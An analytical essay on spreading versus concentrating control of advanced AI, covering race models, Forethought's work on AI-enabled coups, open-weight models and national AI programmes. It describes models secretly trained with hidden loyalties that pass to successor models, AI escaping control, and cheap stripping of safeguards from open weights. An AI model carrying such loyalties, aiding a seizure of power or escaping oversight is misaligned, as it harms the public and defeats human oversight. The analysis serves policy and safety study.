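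Clean air and early warning partly answer Bostrom's argument that very destructive inventions may require mass surveillance. If they prevent enough infections, an outbreak of an engineered virus dies out without anyone having to watch every biologist, just as a computer worm dies out when too few computers can catch it. But the defence has to arrive before the weapon, and some weapons may have no good defence.

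Buterin, though a committed decentraliser, seems to accept this. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a central control that could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. One set of signatures would work for every chip in the world, so none of the bodies could use the system to gain an advantage by switching off only a rival's chips.

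### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought gave the most detailed argument against leaving advanced AI in a few hands. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to process orders and technicians to keep the electricity on, and these people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do these people's work, plotters would no longer need their consent.

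Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could become possible, which can also combine. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law. A developer could secretly train a loyalty into its models, and those models might pass it on to later models they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks much better than anyone else.

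Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the argument rests on what AI systems may soon be able to do. It doesn't assume that any AI turns against its makers. A perfectly obedient system would be ideal for seizing power, so progress in making AI follow instructions could increase this danger while reducing others.

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. They also want armed forces to buy AI from more than one developer. That would not help much if the developers had all started from the same base model, because a hidden loyalty in that model might survive in all their products. To guard against this, a government would need models with separate training histories as well as separate suppliers.

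### A race with more competitors

The best-known argument against spreading control comes from a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
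- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- μ is the importance of capability. If μ is 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If μ is 5, it can make up for only a fifth of that gap.

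The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

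se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this gives a number above 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. In this model, enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If the five teams reduced their enmity to 0.2, they would take every precaution and be safer than the two teams with an enmity of 1.

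The result changes when teams know more. This table shows the chance of disaster in each situation, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas and enmity set at 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

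Armstrong and colleagues find that having more teams in a race to build AI usually increases the danger. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader cuts safety only if the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is more likely when there are more teams. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. They conclude that mergers usually help and that splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations.

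The model ends when the first AI is built, which leaves an important gap. It counts a safe AI as a complete success for the winner, whatever the winner does with it, so a dictator's well-behaved AI would score 1. The model therefore supports having fewer competitors if accidents are the only danger, but it does not address the seizure of power.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage, that is, towards a higher μ. This is an implicit argument for design diversity, because people can choose such an approach only if somebody has kept working on it.

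### Newer models of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different argument. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would destroy it even if it stopped.

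More resources do not always increase the danger. When there are few firms, extra money can let them afford both speed and safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a reason to spread knowledge even if spreading competition is dangerous. In his model, three competing laboratories get through the riskiest stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, and the model is better at comparing policies than at predicting outcomes.

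One policy that does well in the model is for every laboratory to publish each advance in capability immediately. No laboratory could then gain a lead by rushing, so they would all slow to the joint pace without being forced to. Gan admits that real releases fall short because they come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals. His model also covers only loss of control over AI, not criminal use of the published findings. Releasing a finished AI model's weights is a much weaker measure, since the developer can keep its next method secret.

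Gan is less hopeful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

In these models, whether it is safer for rivals to know more about each other depends on what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities generally increases the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms can stop in time if each sees immediately when the other stops. If each finds out only after a delay, neither may dare to stop first, and both may race until disaster is certain. Inspectors could check whether a company has paused its training without publishing how good its models are.

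Even that kind of openness can backfire. If detection is fairly quick and the firms trust each other only moderately, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that even faster detection can solve this problem if the firms trust each other enough.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the dangers of spreading control of AI against those of concentrating it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly everything people can. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought thinks regulation could also slow it. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and some customers want safer products.

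It is unclear how merging the West's AI projects into one would affect a race with China. Combining all the West's chips might give it a longer lead and more time to be careful, but China might respond by combining its own. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target for spies. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, attackers might even have more people and buildings to target.

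A single project would more clearly concentrate power. With no Western competitor, it would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing. It would also probably work more closely with the US government. A law could require it to serve customers and accept oversight, but the government could repeal that law, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, although it calls the question very uncertain.

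Whether spreading control of AI reduces danger depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of falling under the control of a would-be dictator, who succeeds only if every project does, and a 2% chance of letting a disastrous AI escape. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 7% with one project, 6% with three independent projects, and 45% with 30. Three are safer than one because the danger of dictatorship nearly disappears, which outweighs the added danger of an escape. But if each project's chance of an escape is 4%, one project (about 9%) is safer than three (about 12%). Nobody knows the real numbers, but most of the protection against dictatorship comes from the first few independent projects, while each additional project increases the risk of an accident.

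Design diversity does not prevent an escape, because a single failure is enough to cause one, as with the stolen patient records. If three projects with unrelated designs each have a 10% chance of failing, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails. If they share a design and always fail together, the chance is 10%. Systems with different designs are still useful for checking one another before release, but someone has to be able to stop a release when a check fails.

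Forethought considers the design of either arrangement more important than the number of projects. One option it suggests is a central project that trains base models, tests their safety and shares them with many companies to adapt and sell. That would spread access while keeping the most dangerous work in one place. But the companies would all supply versions of one design, and the central project would still choose what to train. Forethought's later note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses a project run jointly by several countries, which might at least prevent one president from controlling it.

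### Open-weight models

Open-weight models spread control of AI faster than a treaty could. The American companies Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models without having paid any Chinese developer. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

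These figures come from a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November with the House committee on competition with China. The report compares Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. The committees fear that AI models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months.

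The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Airbnb runs its models on computers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, and Alibaba can't switch those copies off. But Airbnb still depends on Alibaba for new versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models. A company that has downloaded a model can therefore keep its current service but may fall behind in a year. The best protection is to test a replacement before it is needed.

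Safeguards are the weakest point of open weights. A company that offers its model only through its own computers can block users, watch for attacks and correct mistakes. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all three abilities and can't recall the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier its own developer had considered too dangerous for general release.

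Holding back Mythos Preview had therefore given defenders about five months to repair software, which was useful but short. In late September and early October, an attacker also broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reports do not show whether the attacker would have failed without the tool.

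Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, tried a more durable safeguard. Before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A user can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing requests, but has to work harder to teach it something it never learned. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch.

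But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%. Removing the data cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, so the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of that ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. Anyone with a collection of hacking examples could train the model further on them. Moonshot deserves credit for giving up part of a test score, but the experiment suggests that removing data can't make a very capable open-weight model harmless.

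Open weights add many suppliers and let users choose new purposes, as in the community language projects. They add less diversity of design than one would expect from the number of models. DoorDash's 25 families have plenty of variety in Stirling's sense, but probably little disparity. The House committees also accuse Chinese developers of secretly collecting American models' answers to train their own. If that is true, the Chinese models may share some of the American models' mistakes, which would make them poorer backups.

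*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. These include an American programme to build open-weight models, a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The list may be the best of these ideas, because it would help with any shared model, wherever it came from. For example, a hospital could see that two products with different brands contained the same model.

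### Publicly funded models

In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the weights of a model called Apertus, along with its training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct its training data. The data covered more than 1,000 languages and was about 40% non-English. The developers excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if it had been collected before the request.

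Access to the training data gives researchers a kind of control that open weights alone do not. If Apertus makes a mistake about Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, they can search the data for the cause, correct it and train the model again. A ministry can check whether the developers followed the law. Airbnb can change its copy of Qwen, but it can't search the training data for the cause of an error.

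Apertus's developers still depended on Nvidia, which made the chips in the Swiss supercomputer. The developers used up to about 4,000 of these chips, roughly one four-hundredth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anyone can remove Apertus's safeguards, as with other open models, but a less capable model can do less damage without them.

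A public AI project can slow private firms only if they see it as a serious competitor. Switzerland's Apertus is too small for that, although UChicago News mentions Switzerland as a country advancing something like the cautious public project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A public project that could compete with Anthropic might need tens of billions of dollars a year. It would also give a government control of one of the world's most powerful AI systems, so it would need independent oversight from the start.

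On a small scale, public money is better at supporting a different purpose. Apertus is another transformer, although its data and some of its training methods are unusual. Its developers cared about legal compliance, small languages and letting others repeat their work, and they did not need to attract paying users. A company could pursue the same aims, but it would probably have to justify them to its investors.

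### National AI programmes

Governments also pay for AI so that their countries depend less on foreigners. In 2024 India approved about $1.2 billion for a programme that includes discounted time on AI chips for local companies and researchers. In September 2026 the US Congress took up a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported.

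South Korea's programme shows how hard it is to define a national model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build one and offered them chips and data, planning to eliminate some teams at regular intervals. In January 2026 it dropped the team from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver's model included an image-processing component that Alibaba had trained, and the judges decided the model was not independent enough.

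Such a rule encourages local engineers to learn every step of the work, which could be very useful if foreign companies cut them off. But the rule would still let them train their own parameters from scratch using the same design as everyone else, just as the Korean model Solar Open 2 uses Moonshot's form of attention. The chips would also still be foreign designs, so the US government could still restrict the supply.

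The national government and the companies it chooses gain most of the control. The government can require safeguards that a foreign developer would skip, such as tests in the local language. It can also require censorship. Chinese rules that took effect in 2023, for example, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In Davidson and colleagues' terms, a national model that only a president controls could help that president take power, so courts, legislatures and newspapers would need access to other systems.

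National programmes could also intensify the AI race, because rival states are often more hostile to each other than rival companies are. Most of these programmes, however, are too far behind to affect the race or do much to restrain the leading country. Several smaller countries could pool their chips and engineers, which might give them a model good enough to bargain with, but they would then have to agree on what to use it for.

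A country might train a chatbot on American chips, using a Chinese design, to score well on the same tests as everyone else. It would then have a supplier that its own courts can regulate. That may well be worth paying for, but it is not technodiversity in Hui's sense.
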